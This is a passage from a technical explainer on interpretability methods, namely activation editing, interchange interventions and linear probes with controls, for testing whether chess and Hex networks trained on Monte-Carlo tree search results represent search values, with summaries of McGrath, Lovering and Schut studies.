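The formula from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* can also predict what happens when a represented value changes. Suppose the network represents the values of A, B and C as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0, combines them with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and uses λ = 0.1. If an edit raises A's value to 0.3, then α, the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, rises from about 0.341 to 0.3844. A's probability becomes 0.1 · 0.5/(0.3844 − 0.3), or about 0.59. Because A and B now have the same value, their probabilities are in the ratio of their priors, five to three.

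Repeating the calculation for other values of A gives:

| Represented value of A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raising all three values by the same amount should change nothing, since α rises with them.

Raising A's score would also make A more likely in a network with preference scores and no values, so a rise in A's probability does not distinguish between the two accounts. The ratio of B's probability to C's is more informative. When A's score rises and the other scores stay the same, the softmax keeps this ratio at about 12.5 to 1. With A at 0.59, this would leave 0.38 for B and 0.03 for C. Under the formula, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1, because B's value is close to α, so its probability is much more sensitive to a rise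 in α. The difference is small in this example, but it should show up across many positions. This test would not work on a network trained by the Gumbel method, because its targets are a softmax of the values.

Raising all three numbers equally doesn't change the move probabilities, because a softmax gives the same output when a constant is added to all its inputs. The probabilities therefore can't distinguish values from scores here either, but the value head could help. If it uses the same move values, raising all three by 0.4 should raise its estimate by about 0.4. There would be no reason to expect that if the numbers were only preference scores. An unchanged estimate would be weaker evidence against values, because the value head might estimate the position's value from other activations.

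The exact numbers depend on assumptions that a real network will only roughly meet, because it learns from many searches with different priors and may combine values with other information in a way the formula doesn't include. If A's probability rose to 0.45 instead of 0.59, the network might still represent values. If A's probability fell, or if raising all the values changed the preferred move, either the network would not be using the values as the formula describes or the edit would have changed something else.

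The shape of the response is hard to test with a simple correlation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that when researchers strengthened or weakened internal features of a chess network, its policy output changed almost linearly, with an average correlation of 0.9985 in one test. These features did not specifically represent values. Even the curve in the table, where A gains 0.12, then 0.26, then 0.18, has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line. To distinguish the curve from a line, researchers would have to compare the size of each step.

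### Swapping activations between positions

A researcher can change a represented value with an interchange intervention. The researcher finds two positions that differ in the value of move A but are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, a distant bishop might guard A's landing square in only one of them. The researcher then runs the network on both positions and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the copied part represents A's value, the move probabilities should change as they would if A's value had changed. The activation patching experiments on Leela use this method to test for representations of future moves.

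A test for values that copies activations from one position to another has to use a layer before the final one and copy only the part that supposedly represents the value. Copying all of a layer's activations reproduces the source position's output. In Leela, copying the final activations at A's two squares transfers A's score, whether or not that score has anything to do with value.

Suitable pairs of positions are also hard to find. Moving the bishop changes the value of A, but it also changes which squares are under attack, which moves are legal, and probably the values of B and C. Harding observes that inputs differing in a single property are easy to find only in simple settings.

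Even with a perfect pair, the experiment may fail although the network does represent values. The method assumes that the network represents A's value correctly in the position that supplies the activations. If the network represents it incorrectly there, copying the activations transfers the wrong value. Harding therefore considers the method poorly suited to cases of misrepresentation, where the aim is to find out what would happen if the network had the right value.

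### Removing or shifting a decoded direction

A linear probe corresponds to a direction in the activations along which the predicted value rises. Iterative null space projection, a method from language research, uses such directions to remove information about the value. It trains a probe, deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating these steps until new probes can no longer predict the value.

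The method can remove too little, because it only targets linear probes. Harding cites tests in which a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards, so later layers might recover it too. If removing the value directions from a chess network leaves its play unchanged, the network may still be using the values in some other way.

Deleting A's value could also delete information about material, king safety or the prior, because the directions for different properties may overlap. One safeguard is to delete the same number of random directions and compare the damage. Another is to check that probes for the other properties still give the same readings.

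A less drastic edit adjusts the activations gradually until the probe gives a chosen value. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changes in the readings for other properties. In the three-move test, this would mean raising the reading for A from 0.1 to 0.3 while penalizing changes in the readings for B, C and material. The penalty can only cover properties for which someone has trained a probe.

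A direction that works well for reading a value may work poorly for changing it. Suppose one activation equals the value plus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so moving along its direction raises the first activation and lowers the second. A real change in value would affect only the first, so the later layers receive a combination that such a change would not produce.

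Luo and colleagues found that editing their language models' activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. When they instead edited along the measured differences in activations between cases with different action values, the choices shifted more consistently, especially in later layers. If an edit along a probe's direction fails to change a network's choices, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network does not use the value.

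A successful edit doesn't identify the exact direction the network uses either. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on the board game Othello and variants of it. Probes for two variants had only moderately similar directions, but researchers could use one variant's probe to edit the represented board in the other with comparable accuracy. They applied the edits at all eight layers at once and warn that this may over-intervene.

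Large edits can push activations far outside their normal range, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to value. Later layers may also compensate for an edit in an early layer and hide a real effect. Harding suggests checking each layer after the edit with the logit lens, which passes a layer's activations straight through the output head to see what the network would answer at that point. This would show whether an edit to A's value changed the favoured move for a few layers before the effect disappeared.

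## How is a probe for search values built, and what can make it mislead?

A probe for search values is a regression from the network's activations for a position to a value that a search of the same position produced. Fitting the probe is easy. Most of the work is showing that a high score means the network represents the search value, since the score can also come from the arrangement of the pieces, the network's outputs or the probe's own computation.

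### From positions to a score

McGrath and colleagues probed for human chess concepts with a procedure that also works for search values if the target is changed. They drew 100,000 games at random from an archive of human play and removed duplicate positions. For each graded concept, they sampled 100,000 positions to train the probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For search values, it is safer to keep all positions from a game in the same set. Two positions one move apart have almost the same pieces and often almost the same value, so a probe that memorized one in training can do well on the other in testing.

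Researchers next search each position and record the search value, visit count and prior of every root move. The search settings should match those that produced the training targets. McGrath and colleagues' training runs used 800 simulations per move. Moves with few visits have unreliable values, so researchers can leave them out or give them less weight. If they leave them out, the remaining moves are mostly good ones, and the results provide little evidence about how the network treats bad moves.

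The researchers then run the network once on each position, without search, and store the activations of every layer. AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations per layer, and the Leela model has 49,152. A probe for the value of the whole position can use all of them. A probe for Q(s,a) also needs input that identifies the move. In Leela, one option is to give it only the activations at the move's starting and landing squares, which total 1,536 numbers.

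A linear probe predicts Q as w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues chose w and b to minimize

(1/n) Σ (Q − w · h − b)² + μ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

The first term is the average squared error over the n training examples. The second penalizes large weights and drives many of the probe's weights to exactly zero. Without a penalty, a probe with 49,152 weights could fit almost any 49,152 target values perfectly, including random ones. The researchers tried three values of μ, the strength of the penalty, and kept the one that worked best on the validation positions.

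The usual score is r², the share of the variance in the target that the probe explains on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ (Q − Q̂)² / Σ (Q − Q̄)²

Here Q̂ is the probe's prediction and Q̄ is the average search value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the search values have a variance of 0.16 and the mean squared error is 0.04, r² is 0.75. The score depends heavily on the choice of positions. On balanced positions, where the variance might be only 0.05, the same mean squared error would give an r² of 0.2.

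A probe for the values of single moves can also score well without distinguishing between the moves in a position. Suppose the average move value has a variance of 0.25 across positions, and the values of moves within a position have a variance of 0.02 around that average. A probe that predicts the position's average for every move then has an r² of 0.25/0.27, or about 0.93. To avoid this, researchers can subtract the root value from each move's Q and have the probe predict the difference.

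### Information and usable information

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing data can't add information about anything else. If s is the position, h the activations and Q the search value, then

I(h; Q) ≤ I(s; Q)

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No layer can therefore contain more information about the search value than the board does. If every position produces different activations, each layer contains exactly as much as the board, and this is as true of an untrained network as of a trained one. The finding that "the information is there" says nothing about what the network has learned.

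*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that researchers estimating the mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can build, because any probe gives only a lower bound and a more accurate one gives a tighter bound. By that reasoning, a probe for search values could even run its own search.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a different definition. They illustrate it with encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans, though nobody without the key can use it in practice. Their definition therefore limits the reader to a set F of permitted prediction methods. The uncertainty H_F(Q | h) is the lowest average surprise, −log f(Q | h), that any method f in F can achieve, and H_F(Q) is the same quantity for a reader without the activations. The usable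 information is the difference:

I_F(h → Q) = H_F(Q) − H_F(Q | h)

If F contains every possible method, the usable information equals the mutual information. If F contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, the usable information equals r² times the variance of the target. A linear probe's score therefore measures the information that can be extracted using only weighted sums.

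Processing data can increase its usable information, meaning the information a given kind of probe can extract. Decrypting a message does this, and a layer of a neural network can too. The data processing inequality, under which processing can't add information, therefore doesn't hold for usable information. A chess position determines its search value, but a linear probe on the board only takes a weighted sum of the pieces, which can't capture most tactics. If the probe's r² is 0.4 from the board and 0.7 from the tenth layer, the first ten layers have done computation that makes the value easier to predict. They may have computed the value itself or only features correlated with it.

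The result depends on F, which researchers have to choose for reasons other than the score. *Conditional probing* describes this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. A linear probe tests whether a search value varies along a direction in the activations.

### What the board and an untrained network provide

McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's input to measure what the network's computation adds. A linear probe trained to predict search values from the input would learn a worth for each type of piece on each square. It could learn that a rook is worth more than a knight and that a knight is worth more near the centre, but not whether the knight is under attack.

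The penalty on the weights can make the baseline, a probe on the board input, too weak. The difference in material is an exact weighted sum of the input, yet McGrath and colleagues could predict it well only from the activations of a trained network. They attribute this to the penalty, which limits how many inputs a probe can use. A probe on activations may therefore outperform the baseline partly because activations gather information into fewer numbers. Researchers should tune the penalty separately for the baseline and add piece counts to its input.

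Simple baselines can be hard to beat. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared the activations of BERT, a language model, with a baseline that identified each word but not its context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT than for the baseline in only five of eleven languages.

Probing an untrained network tests whether the architecture alone makes the value easier to predict. Even with random weights, a layer combines information from different squares into thousands of new numbers, some of which can help a probe predict the value. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Accuracy was 91.3% from its representations of single words, 95.7% after a layer with random weights, and 97.8% after the trained layer. The random layer,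 which mixes in information from neighbouring words, thus accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

### Random targets and control tasks

Another error is to credit the network with what the probe has memorized. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers, which should give an r² of about zero on new positions. A higher r² on those positions would indicate a fault in the test, while a high r² on the training positions alone would show how easily the probe memorizes.

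Shuffling the real targets has the advantage of keeping their distribution. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for each task and reported one minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the average error on shuffled targets. For search values, researchers could shuffle Q among the moves within each position. This preserves the position's average value but breaks the connection between moves and values. If a probe did better on the real values than on the shuffled ones, the difference would come from information about individual moves.

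*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing how early a state is. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The equivalent in chess would be to shuffle root values among positions with the same material balance and a similar number of pieces.

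A probe can score well on new data by memorizing a label for each word it saw in training. Random targets that differ for every example don't reveal this, because no probe can predict them on new data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

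On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting the network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on real parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

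A chess version could assign a random number to each kind of move, so that a knight going from g1 to f3 always has the target 0.37. Common moves appear in both the training and test positions, so a probe that can identify them can learn their numbers in training and reproduce them in the test. Identifying the move would also help the probe predict real search values, since some moves are good in most positions where they are legal. A second baseline, which predicts the average search value for each kind of move, would show how well the kind of move alone predicts search values.

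Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, designed a control for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, ran the network on the rearranged boards, and trained probes on the resulting activations. The rearranged boards contain the same information as the originals, but their patterns no longer mean anything in the game. The method suits chess less well because many rearranged positions would be illegal, such as those with pawns on the first rank. A probe might then do worse only because the network had never trained on anything similar.

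Selectivity can mislead too, because a probe that is good at learning new tasks will do well on a control task whatever the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

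### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter.

In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in growing steps to the end. The whole message is short if the activations represent the property simply, because the probe then predicts well after a few examples. If the probe has to memorize the labels, most of them take many bits to send.

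Message length reveals errors that accuracy misses. On ELMo's representations of single words, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Message length also made the comparison with an untrained network clearer. Accuracy differed by only about two points (97.8% against 95.7%), while the message was about 50% longer for the untrained layer.

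Researchers could apply the method to search values by dividing the range from −1 to +1 into 40 intervals of 0.05. Each value would then take about 5.3 bits to encode without a probe. Suppose that probes on two layers both reach an r² of 0.7 with 100,000 training positions, but one is already close to that after 1,000. The description length would be shorter for the layer where the probe learns faster, while r² would be the same for both.

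### What the activations add to the network's outputs

None of these controls accounts for the rough estimate of the search values that can be made from the network's outputs alone. Conditional probing does, by comparing a probe that receives only the outputs with one that receives both the outputs and the activations. Comparing the outputs with the activations alone would be less informative, because a layer might lack something that the outputs contain and still add something new. In the language model RoBERTa, a comparison without this conditioning suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lose only information that the word itself already reveals.

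In an invented example, suppose a probe on the move probabilities and v(s) explains 0.75 of the variance in the search values, and adding the activations raises this to 0.80. Suppose also that the values from two independent searches of the same positions, each with fresh random noise at the root, have a correlation of 0.90. If the noise in the two searches is unrelated and equally large, the position determines 0.90 of the variance in a single search's values and chance determines the rest, so no probe can be expected to explain more than 0.90 of it.

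The outputs therefore leave 0.15 to explain, and the activations add 0.05, or one third of it. Against a perfect score of 1, the same 0.05 would be one fifth of the remaining 0.25. Most of what the second probe predicts can be predicted from the outputs alone, so its score of 0.80 doesn't by itself show how much the activations add.

Averaging several searches reduces the noise. With four searches per position, the three figures would rise to about 0.81, 0.86 and 0.97, but the activations would still close a third of the gap between the lowest figure and the highest. Both searches use the same network to evaluate positions, so they share some errors. These errors do not lower the ceiling, because they are part of the search value and a probe should predict them.

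The 0.05 could still arise without the network representing search values. The approximate formula for a move's search value contains the ratio of its old prior to its visit share, and a linear probe can't divide one number by another. If the baseline receives only the probabilities, the activations might help by supplying them in a more convenient form, such as the policy head's raw scores. The baseline should therefore include logarithms and reciprocals of the probabilities, or use a non-linear probe. The activations might also contain traces of the old prior, which would improve the estimate. To control for this, researchers who have earlier versions of the network could add those versions' move probabilities to the baseline.

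### Material balance and selected puzzles

Material balance is the most obvious confound, since a probe that only counts pieces will partly predict the search value. It helps to add material to the baseline and to test on positions with equal material, where the probe must use other information to predict value.

Piece counts alone may not be a strong enough control, however. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a language model's training data, requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier researchers can build from superficial differences. For search values, the second control would be the best predictor researchers can build from material, king safety, the number of legal moves and similar features, without access to the network.

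A typical puzzle has one winning move, often a check, a capture or a sacrifice, and the alternatives are much worse. A probe trained on puzzles can therefore learn to predict high values for moves that look like solutions, without distinguishing a sacrifice that works from one that fails. A fair test set would include similar positions where the tempting move loses.

Selecting puzzles that the network gets wrong, as in the set of 8,648 used to compare Leela's network with its search, also distorts the comparison between the network's activations and its outputs. The policy output is a weak baseline on these puzzles, so the activations have more room to improve on it. Such a set can help show whether the activations contain information that the network fails to use, but not how much they add in ordinary positions.

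### How strong should the probe be?

A strong probe might compute the value itself rather than read it from the network. This is a realistic risk in chess because Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, evaluates positions with a fairly small network of a few layers. Leela's early layers still represent the board in a readable form, so a neural-network probe on them could learn a similar evaluation if it had enough training positions. If the probe is computing the value itself, it should do almost as well when trained directly on the board, without Leela.

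A weak probe can miss information that a network represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. It warns that a structure may be present even when a linear probe fails to find it.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested both dangers in chess. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress the board from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. The 32 numbers must therefore contain almost everything about the position. Yet as training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from them whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction showed this as accurately as before or more so. The accuracy of a neural-network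 probe followed the reconstruction's trend more closely. Leela's layers are far wider than 32 numbers, so the problem may be less severe in Leela.

Their main experiment asked whether a probe's accuracy shows how much a concept matters to Stockfish. For each of six concepts, they removed all positions containing it from the training data, trained a new network, and had it play 9,000 games against the normal version. The loss in playing strength served as the measure of importance:

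| Concept missing from the training data | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

They then trained linear, decision-tree and neural-network probes on one million positions. The probes' accuracy on the normal network correlated with importance at 0.68 to 0.73. But the probes predicted the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.72. Subtracting the accuracy on the network that had never trained on the concept raised the correlation to 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92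 for the neural-network probe.

With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the ranking of the methods is tentative. The concepts are also simple facts about which pieces are on the board. The most successful comparison has no direct equivalent for search values, because they influence every visit share in the training data and can't be removed by leaving out some positions.

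Even linear probes can mislead. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that a penalty like McGrath and colleagues' makes the choice among activations that rise and fall together arbitrary. Two equally accurate probes may therefore use different activations, and neither identifies where the network stores a value.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares linear probes trained without a penalty to ridge probes, which are trained with a penalty on the squares of their weights. The unpenalized probes predicted their targets, but editing the activations along their directions did not have the effect expected if the network used those directions. In a toy transformer, this happened even with probes trained on every possible input. Ridge probes mostly didn't have this problem when the researchers chose the penalty's strength by how well such edits worked. Choosing it by accuracy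 on held-out positions, as is usual, may therefore select a probe that predicts search values well from directions the network doesn't use.

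## What have probes found in networks trained on search results?

The best-known probing studies of AlphaZero-type networks used targets other than search values. McGrath and colleagues probed a chess network for another program's evaluations, and Lovering and colleagues probed a Hex network for patterns of pieces. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that separate the lines of play a search preferred from those it rejected. These results are evidence about search values only to the extent that each target is related to them.

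### Stockfish's score in AlphaZero's layers

Stockfish 8, the version that McGrath and colleagues used, has a hand-written evaluation function that adds up separate scores for material, king safety, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and other features. The function is static, meaning it scores the position on the board without trying any moves. The researchers used the total and its components as targets, along with 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a side can capture the opposing queen.

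They trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, at many points in a training run of one million steps. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so any change in r² had to come from the network. For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low early in training and began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, it was above 0.75 after ten layers. It levelled off at about 128,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

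The trained network therefore contains much of what Stockfish's function calculates, in a form that a linear probe can read, although the network never trained on that function or on human games. The side that Stockfish scores higher usually wins, so v(s) should also predict Stockfish's total fairly well, which makes this result less surprising. None of McGrath and colleagues' controls used the network's own outputs, so their results don't show whether the activations contain more information about the score than v(s) does.

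Stockfish's total also rates the position as a whole, so the closest search quantity is the root value, not Q(s,a). But the root value is still quite different, because it averages hundreds of evaluations of later positions.

We therefore can't infer much about the r² for the root value from an r² of 0.75 for the static score. Suppose that static scores and root values have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure). The probe's predictions have a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with the static scores. Their correlation with the root values must then lie between 0.39 and 0.99 (0.8 · 0.87 ± √(0.36 · 0.25)), so the probe might explain anywhere from 15% to nearly all of the variance in the root values.

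### Components that fade in later layers

For many concepts, r² rises over the first layers and stays level from about the tenth. In the published version of the study, McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features that were not on their list. Part of the early rise occurs because AlphaZero's network is convolutional, meaning each step combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network needs several layers to connect a bishop to a square at the far end of a long diagonal, so a probe can't detect distant threats in the earliest layers.

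In well-trained networks, by contrast, r² peaks in an early layer and then drops sharply for Stockfish's scores of threats, material and imbalance (which compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight). McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in further computations and then either discards it or stores it in a non-linear form.

The drop could mean that the network combines separate considerations into one estimate of the result, or that its assessments come to differ from Stockfish's. Stockfish's material score includes adjustments for where the pieces stand, and analysts of AlphaZero's games had already suggested that AlphaZero values material differently. When a concept involves judgement, a low r² can't show whether the network lacks the information or weighs it differently.

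### Errors in the direction of the search value

The probe's largest errors in predicting the total score are more informative about search. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions from the tenth layer, about 15 of 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. If Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture, a static count of the pieces puts White a queen behind. Searching one move further corrects this. The researchers' explanation is that Stockfish's search continues through exchanges, so its evaluation function can ignore them. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture.

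In these positions, a probe trained to predict the static score therefore erred toward the search value. This suggests that the tenth layer's activations contain an evaluation based on more than the pieces on the board. The researchers had not tried other layers or cut-offs before they found the pattern, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

However, the errors don't show that the network evaluates the position after the capture. The researchers could also accurately decode whether a side can capture the opposing queen, and a value probe that gave this feature a positive weight would make the same errors. Since v(s) must also account for the capture, we can't use the errors to distinguish the search value from the network value.

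The network also represents some consequences of the opponent's moves. McGrath and colleagues probed for whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were the opponent's turn. The probe's accuracy rose throughout the network, and they conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead.

When the opponent threatens mate, every move that fails to stop it loses, so a network that represents the threat has information about the values of those moves. But the network might just apply a rule that lowers the scores of all those moves, without computing a value for each one.

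An analysis without labels came closest to finding something like a value for single moves. It used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations at each square as a weighted sum of a small number of patterns, here 36 per layer. One pattern appeared to mark the squares the player could move to, with higher weights for better moves. In one position, it marked the square of an undefended enemy queen.

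If that interpretation is right, the network has a graded measure of how good a move is, though the measure could be a preference score rather than a value. McGrath and colleagues interpreted the patterns by looking at examples, and they warn that an interpretation is not definitive until someone has validated it quantitatively. One way to validate this one would be to compare the weights with the search's Q for the same moves.

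### How human concepts predict the value head

In another experiment, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from human concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c lists the position's concept values, w gives each concept a weight, and tanh compresses the result to between −1 and +1, as the last step of the value head does. The researchers fitted the weights at different stages of training, each time on 100,000 positions.

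When c contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights came close to the piece values that chess players traditionally use. When c contained six of Stockfish's component scores, material counted first and the subtler components later. The stages match those that the probes found:

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the value head's output |
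| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility also predict it, and probe accuracy for many concepts begins to rise |
| 64,000 | r² for Stockfish's total score exceeds 0.75 after ten layers |
| 128,000 | r² for the total levels off, and the piece weights are near their traditional values |

Space received a low weight, and only late in training. Imbalance made almost no contribution to the prediction.

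Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions from these stages before he saw the numerical results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps lost games because it misjudged material, and that the version from 64,000 steps was better than the one from 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety.

The concepts therefore became decodable at about the time they began to influence the network's evaluations and play. This timing makes it more plausible that the network uses what the probes detect, but can't establish it. The regression used concept values calculated from the board, not activations, so it describes what v(s) depends on but not how the layers compute it. It also doesn't involve the search.

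### Patterns in Hex

Lovering and colleagues studied a publicly available AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. They chose nine patterns that experienced players recognize. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Another pattern involves dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter which player fills them.

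For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without it. They made the boards without it by moving the pattern's pieces to random places. Each pattern had two versions. In the long-term version, it appeared somewhere on the board, unconnected to the edges. In the short-term version, chains of pieces connected it to the player's edges, so using it correctly was enough to win. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer at 21 checkpoints (saved versions of the network from different stages of training).

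The probes detected both versions with good selectivity relative to shuffled boards, with slightly higher selectivity for the short-term version. Short-term patterns were easiest to decode in the final layers, and long-term patterns in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues conjecture that short-term patterns may take more layers to compute because they require information from more of the board, or that they may be closer to the output because they directly affect the choice of move.

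Value is another possible explanation. A player with a bridge connected to both edges has a forced win, while a player whose bridge pieces are somewhere else usually does not. A probe could therefore distinguish the two kinds of board by the network's estimate of the result, even if the network did not represent bridges. That estimate should be easiest to decode near the output heads.

The shuffled boards don't rule this out, because the network's value estimate, v(s), would be as meaningless on them as any representation of a pattern. A baseline probe given v(s) as input would help, but Lovering and colleagues never gave their probes the value or policy outputs. Even if the probes did detect value, it would be the value of the whole position, not of each move.

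### The search improves before the network

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use the patterns. For each pattern, they built 100 boards where the opponent makes a forcing move and the agent wins only if it answers correctly. For example, if the opponent fills one cell of a bridge, the agent must fill the other. They tested both the agent with search and the policy alone at every checkpoint.

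The agent began to improve about halfway through training, and its pass rates on the behavioural tests rose earlier with search than without. By the end, it could use all the patterns that help a player connect. The behavioural test results also began to improve before probe accuracy did, counting a 5% rise over the starting level as the first improvement.

Lovering and colleagues interpret this order as a sign that the search discovers the patterns and the network then learns them by training to match the search's output. They note that the value head could instead have learned the patterns first, from game results, and the search could then have used the value head's better evaluations.

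The order is good evidence that the network learned how to respond to these patterns from the search, but weaker evidence that it learned any of the search's values. In a forced position near the end of the game, a search can reach finished games and score them exactly, so it can find the right reply even with a poor network. Most of its visits then go to that reply, and the network could learn from them to answer a move in one cell of a bridge with a move in the other. That rule always works for a bridge, and the network can use it without estimating the reply's value.

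The comparison with the probes also has limits. With 21 checkpoints, each interval covers about 5% of the training run, and the tests and the probes start from different levels of accuracy. Probes could easily detect some ladder patterns from the beginning, perhaps because these patterns lie along the edge and have few possible forms, so probe accuracy had little room to improve. Lovering and colleagues also did not test for causation, for example by showing that the agent misplays a pattern on boards where the network fails to recognize it.

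The agent never fully learned to avoid dead cells, where a move cannot affect the game. At the end of training, it still played in dead cells in 25% of the relevant tests, and probes were less accurate for these patterns than for others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it doesn't change the outcome.

The visit-share formula leads to the same conclusion. If every move wins, or every move loses, the search values are about equal, so the formula gives each move a share about equal to its prior. Training on such positions therefore wouldn't teach the network to avoid dead cells. This suggests that differences in search value influence which distinctions the network learns, though it could learn those distinctions without representing the values.

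### Directions that separate good lines from bad ones

Schut and colleagues used the search to decide what to look for. They started from positions where the policy heads of two AlphaZero versions, 75 Elo points apart, ranked different moves highest. They ran a search on each position and extracted its preferred line of play. According to the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the player chooses the move with the highest estimated value at every position on this line.

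The researchers also took inferior lines from the same tree. These lines had lower value estimates or fewer visits, and they branched off from the preferred line at different depths. The researchers excluded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the search's choice between them might have been arbitrary.

They then ran the network on the positions along these lines. Let z⁺(t) be the activations for the position at depth t on the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the activations for the position at the same depth on an inferior line. The concept vector u is the solution to the following problem:

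minimize Σ |uᵢ|, subject to u · z⁺(t) ≥ u · z⁻(t) at every depth t

The resulting vector gives weight to as few activations as possible, while each position on the preferred line scores at least as high as its counterpart. If the preferred line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would meet these conditions, so a working version must exclude it.

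Such a vector is evidence that the network represents the search's preference only if it also works on positions that weren't used to find it. The layer that Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 activations, while a preferred line of ten positions and five inferior lines give at most 50 conditions. Some vector could almost always meet so few conditions, even for randomly chosen lines, just as a large enough probe can fit random targets.

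The researchers tested the fitting method on concepts with human labels. In the last layer before the output heads, the conditions held in 99% of test cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for a set of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Shifting the activations slightly along the vector for a strategic theme made the policy head solve more puzzles on that theme, and more accurate vectors had larger effects. The method can therefore find directions that influence the choice of move, but these tests did not involve the vectors derived from search.

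### Teaching the concepts to a network and to grandmasters

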